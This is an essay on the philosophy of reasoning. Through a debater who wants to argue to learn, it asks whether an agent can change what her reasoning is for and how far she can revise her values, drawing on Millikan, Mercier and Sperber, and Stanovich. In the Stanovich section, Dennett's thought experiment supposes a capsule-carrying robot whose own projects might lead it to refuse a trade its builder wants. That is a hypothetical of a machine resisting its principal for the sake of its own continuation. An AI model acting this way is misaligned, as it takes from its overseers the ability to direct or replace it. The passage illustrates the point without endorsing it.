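# Whether an Agent Can Change What Its Reasons Are For, and How Far It Can Change Its Own Values

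## Reasons, rational standards, values and what they are for

People believe and act for reasons, and they can also examine those reasons. A person may come to think that one of her reasons was poor, that she reasons badly, or that she has been caring about the wrong things. Philosophers study this ability as practical reason when it concerns action and as theoretical reason when it concerns belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, both can be understood as capacities to settle a question by weighing the considerations for and against an answer.

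Nobody designs her own capacity to reason. Natural selection shaped the human brain long before anyone now alive could reflect on it, and families, schools and institutions still shape how each person argues and judges. Early modern philosophers would not have found it odd to ask what this capacity is for. *A Brief History of Rationality*, which presents its story as a simplified model of the past, describes a time when philosophers generally thought of reason as a faculty with its own aim, related to knowledge or understanding. This view became less common as scientists grew suspicious of explanations by purpose, and many philosophers now discuss reasons and rationality with little mention of a faculty. Evolutionary biology has given philosophers a new way to ask what reasoning is for. If reasoning has a purpose because of its history, can a person who reflects on that purpose replace it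 with another? And how far can she change her values, or the rules she reasons by?

### The debater

Suppose a woman learned to argue at a university debating society. At each tournament the organisers announced a motion, assigned her a side by lot and gave her fifteen minutes to prepare. She became good at finding whatever supported her side and at keeping the judges from noticing its weak points. Years later she notices that she does the same thing at home and at work. When a friend questions her politics, she has a rebuttal ready before she has considered whether the friend is right. She now wants to use argument to find out where she is wrong.

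Her worry is realistic. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions that assigned sides at random. Just before they spoke, debaters were already more likely to believe factual claims that helped their own side. They also gave better odds to other teams arguing that side in other rooms. These gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, well below what laboratory studies usually find. The same effect appeared only weakly in how the debaters divided money between charities. The gaps were about the same after an hour of debate, although the debaters then counted more arguments for the opposing side than they had before. Because the sides were random, earlier convictions cannot explain the gaps, so the task of winning must have changed what the debaters believed.

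In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues distinguish two mindsets people bring to an argument. A person who argues to win wants to beat the other side and has no interest in revising her views, while a person who argues to learn wants a more accurate answer. They liken the first to a lawyer, who picks out arguments to build a case, and the second to a judge, who uses arguments to weigh the evidence. The debater has always argued to win and would like to argue to learn.

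### Four things she might change

Her wish might be to change what she values for its own sake, the standards by which she reasons, the function of her capacity to reason, or her beliefs about what reasons she has.

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against believing or doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons people act on. A debater's motivating reason for quoting a survey may be that the judges would like it, whether or not the survey supports the motion. People can also be wrong about what reasons they have. In *Practical reason*, the philosopher John Broome describes someone who intends to drink a glass of what she thinks is gin. If the glass holds petrol but her state of mind is the same as if it held gin, she is equally rational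 in both cases, even though she has a strong reason not to drink the petrol.

Suppose the debater discovers that the survey polled members of only one political party. She stops treating the survey as a reason to support the motion. She still wants to win, she still judges evidence by the same rules, and the capacity that produced her new verdict still has whatever purpose it had before. Ordinary reasoning consists largely of changes like this, and nobody doubts that people make them.

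A final value, which philosophers also call an intrinsic desire or ultimate end, is something a person cares about for its own sake and not as a means to something else. If the debater used to value winning for its own sake and now values holding true views for its own sake, she has changed a final value. But she might announce the same new aim after a much smaller change. If a coach persuaded her that people who know where they are wrong win more tournaments, she would look keenly for her errors, but only as long as this helped her win, because winning would still be her final value.

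How a change of final value affects a person's reasons depends on where reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lays out the dispute. On a desire-based theory, a person has reason to do what would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. On a value-based theory, the ends she has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of her wants. The standard test case is a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to intend to press it, while a value-based theory presumably does not. If a desire-based theory is right, the debater who comes to love truth gives herself new reasons. If a value-based theory is right and truth is worth caring about, she already had those reasons and has come to respond to them.

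A rational standard is a rule by which reasoning or choice counts as good or bad. The usual example is means-end coherence, roughly the rule that someone who intends an end should intend the means she believes it requires. More precisely, a person violates it if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example for each part of that belief. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but will not fly there is not incoherent if she thinks she could go by sea, so the means has to be necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth believes that it will hurt, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it to hurt. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student knows she will eventually have to submit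 the final paperwork, but she need not intend to do so until then.

The debater breaks the rule if she intends to find out whether her view of a tax is right, believes that she will find out only if she now resolves to read its best critic, and does not resolve to do so. The rule does not require the end to be good, so the madman who intends to press his button is perfectly coherent. Philosophers largely agree that an incoherent person has violated some requirement, but they disagree about which requirement it is and about whether people ought to be coherent as such.

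At least some rational standards can change. As a competitor, the debater accepted a claim once she had an answer to every objection an opponent had raised. She might adopt a stricter rule that also requires her to look for objections nobody has raised yet. She could do this while still caring only about winning, since her next opponent may be cleverer. On topics she knows well, the two rules may lead to the same verdicts, so her beliefs about particular reasons need not change either. It is much less clear that she could replace means-end coherence in the same way.

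### Functions, effects and purposes

The function of a trait is what the trait is for, which differs from what it does and from what anybody wants it to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a beating noise, and *Function and Teleology* argues for treating these effects differently. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so the pumping, unlike the noise, explains why creatures with hearts exist now. A doctor can use the noise to examine a patient, but her purpose does not make noise what hearts are for. Pumping can also be the heart's function without anyone having intended it.

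The philosopher Larry Wright put the idea into a formula in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports it, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Later philosophers tied the formula to natural selection. They define a trait's selected-effect function as the effect of its earlier copies that explains why the trait persisted or spread. This definition excludes accidental usefulness, such as the nose's ability to hold up spectacles. Its defenders argue that it also makes sense of malfunction, because a damaged heart that cannot pump fails to do what hearts are there to do. Rival theories define a part's function by what it contributes to its system, without appeal to the history of selection.

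Selected-effect functions change. Feathers may have spread at first because they helped in mating displays, later because they helped keep animals warm, and later still because they made good surfaces for controlling flight, but no bird decided on these changes.

Fisher and colleagues mention Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's proposal that the primary function of reasoning is social. Suppose, just as an example, that human reasoning persisted because it helped people win others over. By the definition above, winning people over would still be the biological function of the debater's reasoning even if she revised her beliefs about her reasons, came to love truth and adopted stricter standards. Using it to find her own mistakes would be like the doctor's use of the heartbeat. Conversely, if reasoning came to persist over many generations because it exposed errors, a distant descendant might have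 a capacity with a new function and still share the debater's old love of winning, her old standards and her old opinions.

### What shaped her, and what she can do about it

Biological, social and self-shaping all helped make her the arguer she is. Evolution gave her, like other people, a brain that can produce and follow arguments. The debating society's judges gave points for some habits and not for others. She also shaped herself by joining the society, practising for hours, and keeping the tricks that worked for her.

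These influences can favour different things. The tournaments may well have strengthened the bias she now wants to lose, whatever biology contributed to it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters received higher scores when their beliefs happened to fit the side they had drawn. Things outside biology can also persist because of their effects. A club keeps a training drill because it helps its teams win, and a person keeps a habit because it has worked for them. This is one reason some philosophers recognise derived functions that arise within a single lifetime.

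Self-modification is a change that an agent deliberately makes to her own values, standards or ways of reasoning. It is direct if she makes the change simply by deciding on it, and indirect if she does something else that will change her over time, such as training, keeping different company or building a habit.

Some states of mind are easier to change by choice than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason notes that people commonly revise their beliefs and intentions by reflecting. Emotions can also be apt or misplaced, as when someone fears a thing they know to be harmless, but people do not typically deliberate their way into or out of them. So the debater can resolve tonight to read her critics, but she cannot in the same way resolve to stop enjoying a crushing reply. She may also fail to act on her resolution, just as people sometimes judge that they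 should go back to work and then read a mystery novel for another hour.

The aim of arguing is easy to change for a few minutes at a time. Fisher and colleagues paired people who disagreed about subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and had them argue online in three four-minute exchanges. They told some pairs to outperform the other person and other pairs to learn as much as they could. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that at least one side must be wrong. Those told to win averaged 4.24, and those told to learn averaged 3.39. A separate group who had not argued averaged 4.44, which suggests that the instruction to learn caused the difference. A later experiment found a smaller gap of the same kind among people who only prepared for an exchange that never took place.

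A line or two of instruction can therefore change how people understand a question. The direction of the change is a little awkward for the debater, though, because she wants to learn where she is wrong, and people who set out to learn became less inclined to think that anyone had to be wrong.

A settled habit seems harder to change. At two of their tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize for accurate answers from 5 euros to 50 and found that the larger prize did not reduce self-persuasion by a statistically significant amount. More experienced and more successful debaters showed less self-persuasion in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence in their side. Expert adjudicators predicted the effect, so the bias persists even though people in the debating world know about it. However, these debaters still had a debate to win, and the researchers did not follow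 anyone who had spent years trying to argue differently. The results are evidence that wanting accuracy somewhat more is not enough to change the habit, but they do not show that the habit cannot change.

Indirect methods might do better. Earlier work that Fisher and colleagues cite found that arguing in private makes people inclined to learn, while arguing in public makes them more inclined to win. The debater could therefore have her disagreements in private rather than in meetings, and look for friends who think better of her when she concedes a point. Much of the resulting change would happen without her attention. Broome observes that a person can become more rational through a process that happens inside her without her exercising any ability. The debater's change would still count as self-modification, because she started the process for the sake of its result.

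The answer to the main question is yes only if the debater's own reflection explains a lasting change in what her reasoning is for, so that her reasoning persists in its new form because it exposes her mistakes. Using argument to look for her errors on one evening would not be enough. Her final values and standards, including the ones she began with, would also have to be open to change in the same way, for reasons she could recognise. The answer is no if every such change is a new use of a capacity whose history has already settled its function, or a new means to a value or standard that never changed. The answer could also be yes for values but no for certain standards, or for the function.

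## The view that selection fixes what reasoning is for

The debater wants the purpose of her reasoning to become finding her own mistakes. Some philosophers would say that she cannot decide this. On their view, what a capacity is for depends on why it exists, and her capacity to reason exists because of events long before she had any wishes about it. She can use it as she likes, but using it in a new way does not give it a new function.

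The American philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed this idea in detail since the 1980s. She calls such purposes proper functions, where "proper" means "own", as in "property". Millikan (2002) explains in *Biofunctions* that a proper function sets a standard that a thing can fall short of, without implying that it would be good to meet it. So even if winning people over is a function of the debater's reasoning, it does not follow that she ought to do so.

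### Functions that come from copying

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defines proper functions in two parts. The first part covers direct functions, which extend selected-effect functions to anything that gets copied, including organs, customs and words. *Biofunctions* adds that the copied feature must have competed with real alternatives and won because of its effect. Without this condition, every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function, since each stage helps bring about the next round.

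Millikan explains a thing's function by its history in order to account for malfunction. If a thing's function were whatever it is now disposed to do, a diseased heart that cannot pump would have no function to fail at. A critic who replies that the heart would pump under normal conditions has to say which conditions are normal. They can't be average conditions, because on average the universe is almost empty and almost at absolute zero. Nor can they be the conditions in which a mouse would do best, since those include a world without cats. Millikan ties normal conditions to those in which the mouse's ancestors actually lived when their dispositions helped them survive.

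This answer implies that if molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of the debater, neither the copy's heart nor its rebuttals would have any function, even though it would rebut objections as quickly as she does. Millikan accepts this odd result and compares the copy to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. DiDomenico (2014), in *Teleofunctionalism and the Normativity of Practical Rationality*, reports an objection by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder that a creature with no evolutionary past could still act rationally or irrationally. If Schroeder is right, the standards of good reasoning do not depend on the history of the capacity to reason, although its function still might.

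### The chameleon and the otter

The second part of Millikan's definition covers things that are not copies of anything. Her usual example is a chameleon's skin, on the assumption that its changes of colour are camouflage. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the changes may also serve as signals to other chameleons.

A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism that rearranges its pigments. Selection favoured this mechanism for making the skin match whatever the animal was sitting on, so its direct function is to produce a match, not any particular colour. When the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism temporarily has the job of turning the skin brown. Roloff states the general rule that a product's derived functions are those its producer carries out by first making the product. The mechanism hides the chameleon from predators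 by first turning it brown, so the brown colour has the derived function of hiding the chameleon.

If the chameleon sat on a pattern that none of its ancestors had met, and its skin matched, the skin's new pattern would still have the function of hiding it. Derived functions can therefore be new in their details, but Millikan warns against treating them as new in any deeper way. She calls them "fragments torn from the same old relational functions".

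Millikan extends this account to learning. Young sea otters learn from their mothers what to eat, and the learning mechanism has the function of making them eat whatever their mothers eat. If a mother eats sea urchins, her pup acquires a disposition whose derived function is to collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalone, the pup's disposition has a different function. The dispositions have these functions without any otter having to think about them. *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* gives a human case, in which one person smiles whenever another blinks, until the smiles have trained the other to blink. The blinks now have the purpose of producing smiles, even if the person blinking doesn't know this.

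Millikan treats reasoning from premises as one more kind of learning mechanism. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had cited reading, writing and arithmetic as uses of the brain that could not plausibly be adaptations. She replies that people acquire these skills through general mechanisms such as imitation, instruction and inference, and that the skills have functions in the same way that a chameleon's brown skin does. The debater's habit of producing instant rebuttals would also have a derived function, even if none of her ancestors ever debated.

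### Customs and conscious intentions

Customs get their functions differently, because people copy them from one another. A greeting ritual has a direct function if earlier greetings had some effect that led people to keep copying the ritual, even if no genes for greeting are involved. Richard Dawkins used the word "memes" for things that spread by imitation. According to Trakakis's (2005) review of *Varieties of Meaning*, by Millikan, Millikan thinks the underlying function of memes is to help people coordinate. A debating drill that new members copy because it wins rounds has the more specific function of winning rounds, even if the coach thinks it makes students wiser.

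A conscious intention differs from a trained blink because it works through an inner representation of its goal. Millikan explains this with the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in a pattern that maps the nectar's direction, and the other bees fly where the pattern points. Even if a dance points in a direction that no bee in the lineage has danced before, its function is to send bees that way. If one animal contained the map, the system that draws it and the system that reads it, that animal would have a simple kind of thought. Human intentions use a much richer system of representation, but on Millikan's account they too have the function of bringing about what they represent. So the debater's intention to find the flaw in her view of a tax has the derived function of getting her to find it.

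An agent might object that she can know what she intends just by thinking about it, without knowing any facts about evolution. Millikan regards this as an old assumption that philosophers have rarely defended. Millikan points out that Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what someone means by a word depends partly on her relations to the world outside her head. If meaning can depend on relations that are not open to introspection, Millikan sees no reason to rule out relations to the past.

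### When purposes conflict

*Varieties of Meaning* (2004) opens with somebody trying not to blink. In a review of the book, Raiskums (2005) describes the conflict between this conscious aim and the reflex that protects the eye. Millikan argues that the reflex's purpose is as real as the person's, and that no interesting theoretical line separates the two. Both purposes come from some form of selection, and either can fail. The intention works through a representation and the reflex does not, but she treats this as a difference in how a purpose is carried out.

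Knowing about a purpose does not change it either. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes, uses the example of a taste for sweet food. A person can learn why this taste evolved and still want sweets as much as before. Likewise, the debater will not change what her reasoning is for by reading about its origins.

However, if Millikan is right that no interesting line separates the two kinds of purpose, the purposes that came from the debater's genes are no more real than her own. When she holds her eye open for an eye drop, she achieves her purpose by thwarting that of the blink reflex, and the theory does not imply that she should have blinked. Customs can serve yet other purposes. The lecture notes suggest that astrology may persist because it serves something other than the good of its followers. Likewise, the debater may have copied a drill that persists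 because it pleases judges, and practised it in the hope of becoming wiser, using a brain that evolved for neither purpose.

DiDomenico uses functions to explain more than Millikan does. He argues that natural selection gave people a capacity to represent things as reasons for action, and that the function of this capacity explains why people ought to be rational. Schroeder had raised a difficulty for any such proposal. Selection might have favoured having sex with fertile partners whatever the social and moral consequences, and this would not make it reasonable. DiDomenico answers that selection explains why people can treat considerations as reasons, but that upbringing and experience also help determine which considerations they treat that way. This distinction is useful to the debater whether or not his larger argument succeeds, because it means the capacity's function can stay fixed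 while what she counts as a reason changes greatly.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Millikan's theory explains what makes something the function of reasoning, but identifying that function requires evidence about the past. In *Evolution, Communication and the Proper Function of Language* (2000), Origgi and the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber use her theory to discuss how language evolved, although they disagree with her about language itself. Sperber and the psychologist Hugo Mercier later proposed a function for reasoning, first in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and then in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017).

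Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean only thinking about reasons, which excludes fast inferences such as recognising a face or sensing that a driver is about to turn. Their hypothesis starts from the problem that people depend on what others tell them, and others can be mistaken or dishonest. A listener who believes only people she already trusts will miss much that is true, and a speaker whom nobody trusts cannot pass on what she knows. Arguments help them both, because the listener can check the speaker's reasons for herself. The 2017 book gives equal weight to justification, in which people offer reasons to show that they acted sensibly and others use those reasons to judge them.

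If reasoning evolved for these purposes, we would expect people to look mostly for reasons that support their own side. They need not begin with their best argument, since a listener will object if a weak one fails to convince her. We would expect them to be more demanding as listeners. They should therefore reason badly when they think alone about an opinion they already hold, and better when they discuss it with people who disagree. It is hard to explain why people are so poor at looking for evidence against their own views if reasoning evolved to correct a lone thinker's beliefs.

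Psychologists have often tested this with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

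David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a puzzle of this kind to 143 American undergraduates (*Collaborative Reasoning*, 1998). Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six. At the individual success rate, only about four groups in ten would have included someone who could solve the puzzle alone, so discussion seems to have done more than spread an answer that one member already had. Twenty groups is a small sample, but later studies have found a similar advantage. Thomas Castelain and colleagues (2016) found that discussion also improved reasoning among Maya people in Guatemala, so the effect is not limited to Western students.

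Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested the other half of the prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants answered a series of reasoning problems, gave an argument for each answer, and then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other participants. One of these was secretly their own. Among those who did not notice, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer, so they were not simply being hostile to a stranger. These percentages leave out everyone who recognised their own argument, and people who forget an argument so quickly may not have thought hard about it. Even so, the experiments show that many people can see what is wrong with their argument once they stop regarding it as their own.

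### How far the evidence goes

These experiments measure what people do now, while the hypothesis is about why reasoning evolved. On Millikan's theory, what a trait does well today is evidence of its function but does not determine it. Groups might also do better simply because several people catch more mistakes than one. The same is true of checking a long sum, and that does not show that arithmetic exists for the sake of groups. The bias towards one's own side is stronger evidence, since the hypothesis predicts it and most rival hypotheses need an extra assumption to account for it. But the bias could also be a by-product of something else, such as the way memory brings up ideas that fit what a person is already thinking about.

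A different criticism is that reasoning is also useful to people thinking alone. The psychologist Jonathan Evans titled his reply to the 2011 paper *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*. A hunter who works out where a wounded animal must have gone benefits from her conclusion even if she never has to defend it. Mercier and Sperber can answer that such conclusions come mostly from fast inference and that she rarely needs to think about reasons as such. This answer depends on how they distinguish reasoning from other inference, which critics dispute.

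Discussion also works unusually well on the card puzzle because one member of a group can prove the right answer to the others. Arguments about tax or abortion seldom end with a proof. In the debating tournaments, an hour of argument left the gap between the two sides' beliefs about as wide as before. Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to help when people disagree but share an interest in the truth, and a team in a final has no such interest, so this result does not refute them. But it does make the improvement from 9 to 75 per cent on the puzzle a poor guide to what the debater can expect from an argument about politics.

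None of these criticisms shows that the hypothesis is false. Persuasion and justification are plausible functions of reasoning, but the evidence does not establish that they are the only ones. Millikan's theory gives a further reason to doubt that reasoning has only one function. She holds that most biological traits have many functions and that no trait has a single one that deserves to be called *the* function. Mercier and Sperber's own account allows for at least two, since producing arguments helped speakers to convince others and evaluating arguments helped listeners to avoid bad ones. The debater could use the second ability in her project by writing down her case, putting it away for a month, and then reading it as though an opponent had sent it.

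### Whose purposes are they?

The philosopher Subrena Smith disputes Millikan's claim that no interesting line separates biological from intentional purposes. In *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020), she applies to the mind biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which describe how something works in the present, and ultimate explanations, which describe why it evolved. She allows that both intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them may have proper functions. But she argues that intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense and the mechanisms in the ultimate sense, so a person's purposes cannot be reduced to those of her brain. For example, the debater may read a book by her best critic because she means to find out where she is wrong. That intention explains why she is reading the book, while the evolution of her brain explains how there came to be a creature that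 can form such intentions.

Derived functions supply part of a reply to Smith. For Millikan, the debater's intention is not merely for survival, because it has the derived function of getting the debater to find her mistake, which is what she would say it is for. Millikan also agrees that there are two kinds of explanation. In *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, Millikan writes that research into why a trait exists cannot conflict with research into how it does its work. A proximate explanation of the intention therefore does not show that its purpose has some source other than history. Smith can still insist that the debater's aim would be a purpose whatever its history, which returns the argument to whether the accidental copy could aim at anything. But even if Smith is right that the debater's intentions have purposes in their own right, the machinery she reasons with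 keeps its evolved functions. Smith's objection therefore threatens the claim that there is no interesting line, but not the claim that selection fixes the function of the capacity.

Javier González de Prado Salas raises a more damaging objection. He argues that the purposes natural selection creates belong to lineages, whereas intentions belong to individuals. When people punish someone for an act, the punishment falls on the person who acted, but natural selection does not correct a failing trait in the individual that has it. If a gazelle's poor eyesight gets it killed, its death does not improve its eyes. Its death changes how many gazelles in later generations have eyes like them. Selection therefore shapes the chain of ancestors and descendants, and the purposes it creates belong to that chain.

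One reply is that an individual can inherit a standard from its kind, as a particular murder is wrong because murder is wrong. González de Prado Salas answers that people still hold the individual murderer responsible for the individual act, and that selection does nothing comparable. Millikan's defenders can reply that requiring something comparable to punishment may be too strict. A doctor who says that a patient's heart is failing is talking about that heart, not a lineage of hearts, and her statement would be hard to make sense of if only lineages had functions. This seems enough to show that individual organs can have functions, but it is less clear that those functions are the individual's own purposes.

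A better reply for purposes like the debater's is that selection also takes place within a lifetime. The judges' marks changed her by rewarding some of her habits and not others. But this reply weakens the view, because the history that settles what her reasoning is for would then include things that she did and can still do. Roloff argues that whatever such learning produces still has functions derived from the evolved mechanisms that do the learning. Justin Garson and David Papineau, whom he criticises, think that selection within a lifetime can create functions directly.

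### What the debater may change

On this view, the debater can change a lot. She can give up caring about victory, adopt stricter rules for accepting a claim, and stop treating judges' approval as a reason to quote a survey. Her intention to find her own mistakes has a function of its own, and so will any habit of self-criticism that her learning mechanisms produce. She can also help a custom acquire a new direct function, if she teaches a drill at the debating society and later members keep copying it because it exposes their errors.

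An agent cannot decide what her capacity to reason is for, because its direct functions depend on what earlier copies of it did. Those functions could change only over generations, as the functions of feathers did. The purposes she gives her reasoning are, in Millikan's terms, applications of functions that it or some other evolved mechanism already had.

How much this view limits her depends on how broadly one describes the evolved functions. A pigment mechanism can only match skin to a background, so its products can have only a narrow range of functions. If human reasoning had the single function of winning people over, a private search for her own errors would be only an unusual use of it. If evolved mechanisms for learning and reasoning have the more general function of forming beliefs and aims that fit a person's circumstances, almost any purpose she could come to have might be a derived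 function of something in her. The only purpose she could not then give her reasoning is one that does not derive from its history.

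## The view that individuals can turn reasoning to their own ends

The debater could accept Millikan's account of where her reasoning came from and still wonder why its evolved function should matter to her. Keith Stanovich, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that that function need not settle what she does. He agrees that people exist because bodies like theirs were good at getting genes copied. But he thinks people can work out where their own interests differ from what spreads their genes, and act on their own interests instead. He adds that they should be equally suspicious of goals they have picked up from other people.

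### Genes, people and the long leash

Stanovich borrows two terms from Richard Dawkins. A *replicator* passes on its structure more or less intact through copying. A *vehicle* carries replicators and deals with the world around it, and its success affects how many copies of them are made. Genes are replicators and people are vehicles. People do not copy themselves, because each child gets a random half of a parent's genes and that share halves again with each generation. Dawkins points out that Elizabeth II, a direct descendant of William the Conqueror, quite probably had none of his genes.

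Dawkins and Stanovich both write about the interests of genes. Genes have no desires, so a gene's "interests" are whatever would make it more common than its rivals. These usually include the health of the person who carries it, but not always. A gene that made people ill at seventy could still spread if it helped them have more children at twenty.

Susan Blackmore, in a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, explains how a person can have goals that do not serve the spread of her genes. The genes of a bacterium may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances. An animal that lives for decades will meet situations that no inherited list of instructions could cover. NASA's engineers faced a similar problem with their Mars explorer, because radio signals took too long for anyone on Earth to steer it. They gave it general goals and enough flexible intelligence to pursue them by itself. Human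 genes likewise produce a brain that has some general goals and can make its own plans.

Stanovich also uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who wants their frozen body to last 400 years builds a robot to carry the capsule and find energy for it. After 300 years the robot is wearing out. It meets a larger machine that will look after the capsule for the last century in exchange for all the robot's remaining energy and parts. The builder would want the robot to accept. But a robot flexible enough to survive for 300 years may by then have projects of its own, and accepting the trade would end them.

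Contraception is the standard human example. People who wanted sex left more descendants, whether or not they wanted children, so selection favoured a desire for sex. People who could plan ahead then noticed how sex leads to pregnancy and found ways to prevent it. A couple who use contraception get what they want but leave fewer copies of their genes. In *Two-Track Minds*, Ronald de Sousa uses this case to illustrate his remark that rationality often consists in going against nature.

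Stanovich explains how people do this by distinguishing two kinds of mental process. Some run automatically whenever something triggers them. Others let a person think about a situation without treating it as real, an ability Stanovich calls decoupling in the interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, about twenty years after the book. Decoupling lets someone imagine an action without taking it. More importantly here, it lets her imagine having a goal she does not have and compare it with her current goals.

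Automatic responses can come from practice as well as from genes. Stanovich includes rules that people have practised until they no longer need to think about them, which fairly describes the debater's instant rebuttals. He also says that the vast majority of automatic responses are rational, so the debater needs to overrule hers only when they conflict with what she wants on reflection.

Some critics doubt that conflict with genes explains many errors in reasoning. In one experiment, people choose between a lottery with eight winning tickets in a hundred and one with a single winning ticket in ten. Many choose the first, although it gives them a lower chance of winning. Sven Walter, in a 2006 review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, asks how such mistakes could have benefited anyone's genes. He adds that someone who misjudges probabilities needs a class in probability more than she needs to try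 harder. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia* defends the choice, arguing that outside the laboratory eight ways to win are more useful than one. In the interview, Stanovich gives more weight than many earlier theories did to whether people have learned the relevant rules, which partly answers Walter. The argument about contraception still holds, since it requires only that people's goals sometimes conflict with the spread of their genes.

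The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, reject Stanovich's way of judging success. They argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods that people developed for modern goals such as scientific knowledge. From an evolutionary perspective, they write, "these are the wrong goals". Stanovich could agree but reply that a person deciding how to live need not take that perspective. For example, if the debater wants to know whether a tax works, a method that would have made her ancestors popular won't help her find out.

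### Goals that come from other people

A woman who stops acting in the interests of her genes may start acting in those of her debating society instead. Stanovich applies Dawkins's idea of memes to beliefs and goals, which can spread from person to person without being true or helping the people who hold them.

*A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of one of his later books, gives four reasons why an idea might spread. It may help the people who hold it. It may suit dispositions they already have. It may lead them to have more children, who learn it from them. Or it may have some feature that makes people pass it on, like a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. Only the first is a reason to be glad to have the idea.

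Careful thought about one's principles is not always a better guide than feeling, either. Blackmore recounts Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck feels guilty because his society has taught him that helping Jim is wrong. His sympathy for Jim is a much better guide than this moral rule, which he absorbed as a child without examining it. Stanovich therefore distinguishes ideas people acquire by reflection from those they acquire without it.

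In a part of the book titled "Which Memes Are Good for Us?", Stanovich suggests some tests. A person should avoid ideas that would damage her body. She should accept beliefs only if they are true, because false beliefs get in the way of most goals. She should prefer goals that leave her a wide choice of other goals later, and she should avoid ideas that resist evaluation.

An idea can resist evaluation in several ways. *A Taxonomy of Bias* mentions claims that no evidence could refute, doctrines that make blind faith a virtue, and beliefs too risky to test. Some groups that practise female genital mutilation believe a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. A family could test this only by doing something they believe would kill the baby.

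Suppose the debating society taught the debater never to concede a point. The rule does her body no harm, and it may well be true that concessions lose rounds, as the rule assumes. The rule does worse on the other two tests. Someone who never concedes anything finds it hard to learn from other people, so the rule cuts her off from goals that depend on learning. It is also hard for her to evaluate, because she will treat anyone who criticises it as an opponent and look for a rebuttal.

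The tests would also count against some goals that seem admirable. A firefighter risks her body, and a woman who has a child closes off some later choices. So failing a test is a reason to look harder at a goal but not always a reason to give it up.

### Repairing the boat at sea

The debater did not invent these tests or the standards she needs to apply them. Bellini-Leite (2020), in *Reforma cognitiva na educação*, a chapter on Stanovich's ideas about education, notes that people use some memes to select others. The memes that do the selecting can include a preference for simpler explanations, the rules of probability, a religion, a political allegiance or a sense of fashion. According to Blackmore, Stanovich accepts that nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to judge them all.

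Many philosophers have looked for such a standpoint in a person's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. The forum post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a discussion of these from Stanovich's later book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*. In his example, a smoker called John prefers to smoke but would prefer to prefer not to. John can ask himself which preference matters more to him. If he sides with the wish to change, he has more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he cares more about smoking, the wish to change may fade. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, Stanovich calls agreement between the levels of preference "rational integration".

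The debater has a similar conflict, since she enjoys a crushing reply but wishes she did not. Her wish may not express what she really wants. Stanovich disagrees with philosophers who always give priority to the highest-order preference, because a person can absorb a harmful higher-order preference from the people around her just as she can absorb a harmful desire. Huck, for example, might well have wished that he did not want to help Jim.

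Stanovich instead proposes a method named after the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors repairing a boat at sea. The sailors cannot bring the boat ashore and rebuild it from the keel, so they stand on some planks while they replace others. The debater might begin by trusting her friend's honesty and her own ability to check a source. Relying on these, she examines her habit of instant rebuttal and finds that it often leads her to dismiss points that turn out to be right. Later she can use what she has learned about evidence to ask whether her friend is as reliable as she thought. She can examine any part of her outlook this way, but not all of it at once.

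Stanovich admits that the repair may fail, because the sailors may be standing on a rotten plank. He also reports that the struggle for rational integration can make a person's ordinary preferences less stable, so that they depend more on how a choice is presented. This is one reason humans often do worse than bees by the formal standards of consistent choice. While the debater is changing, she may well be less consistent than she was when she only wanted to win.

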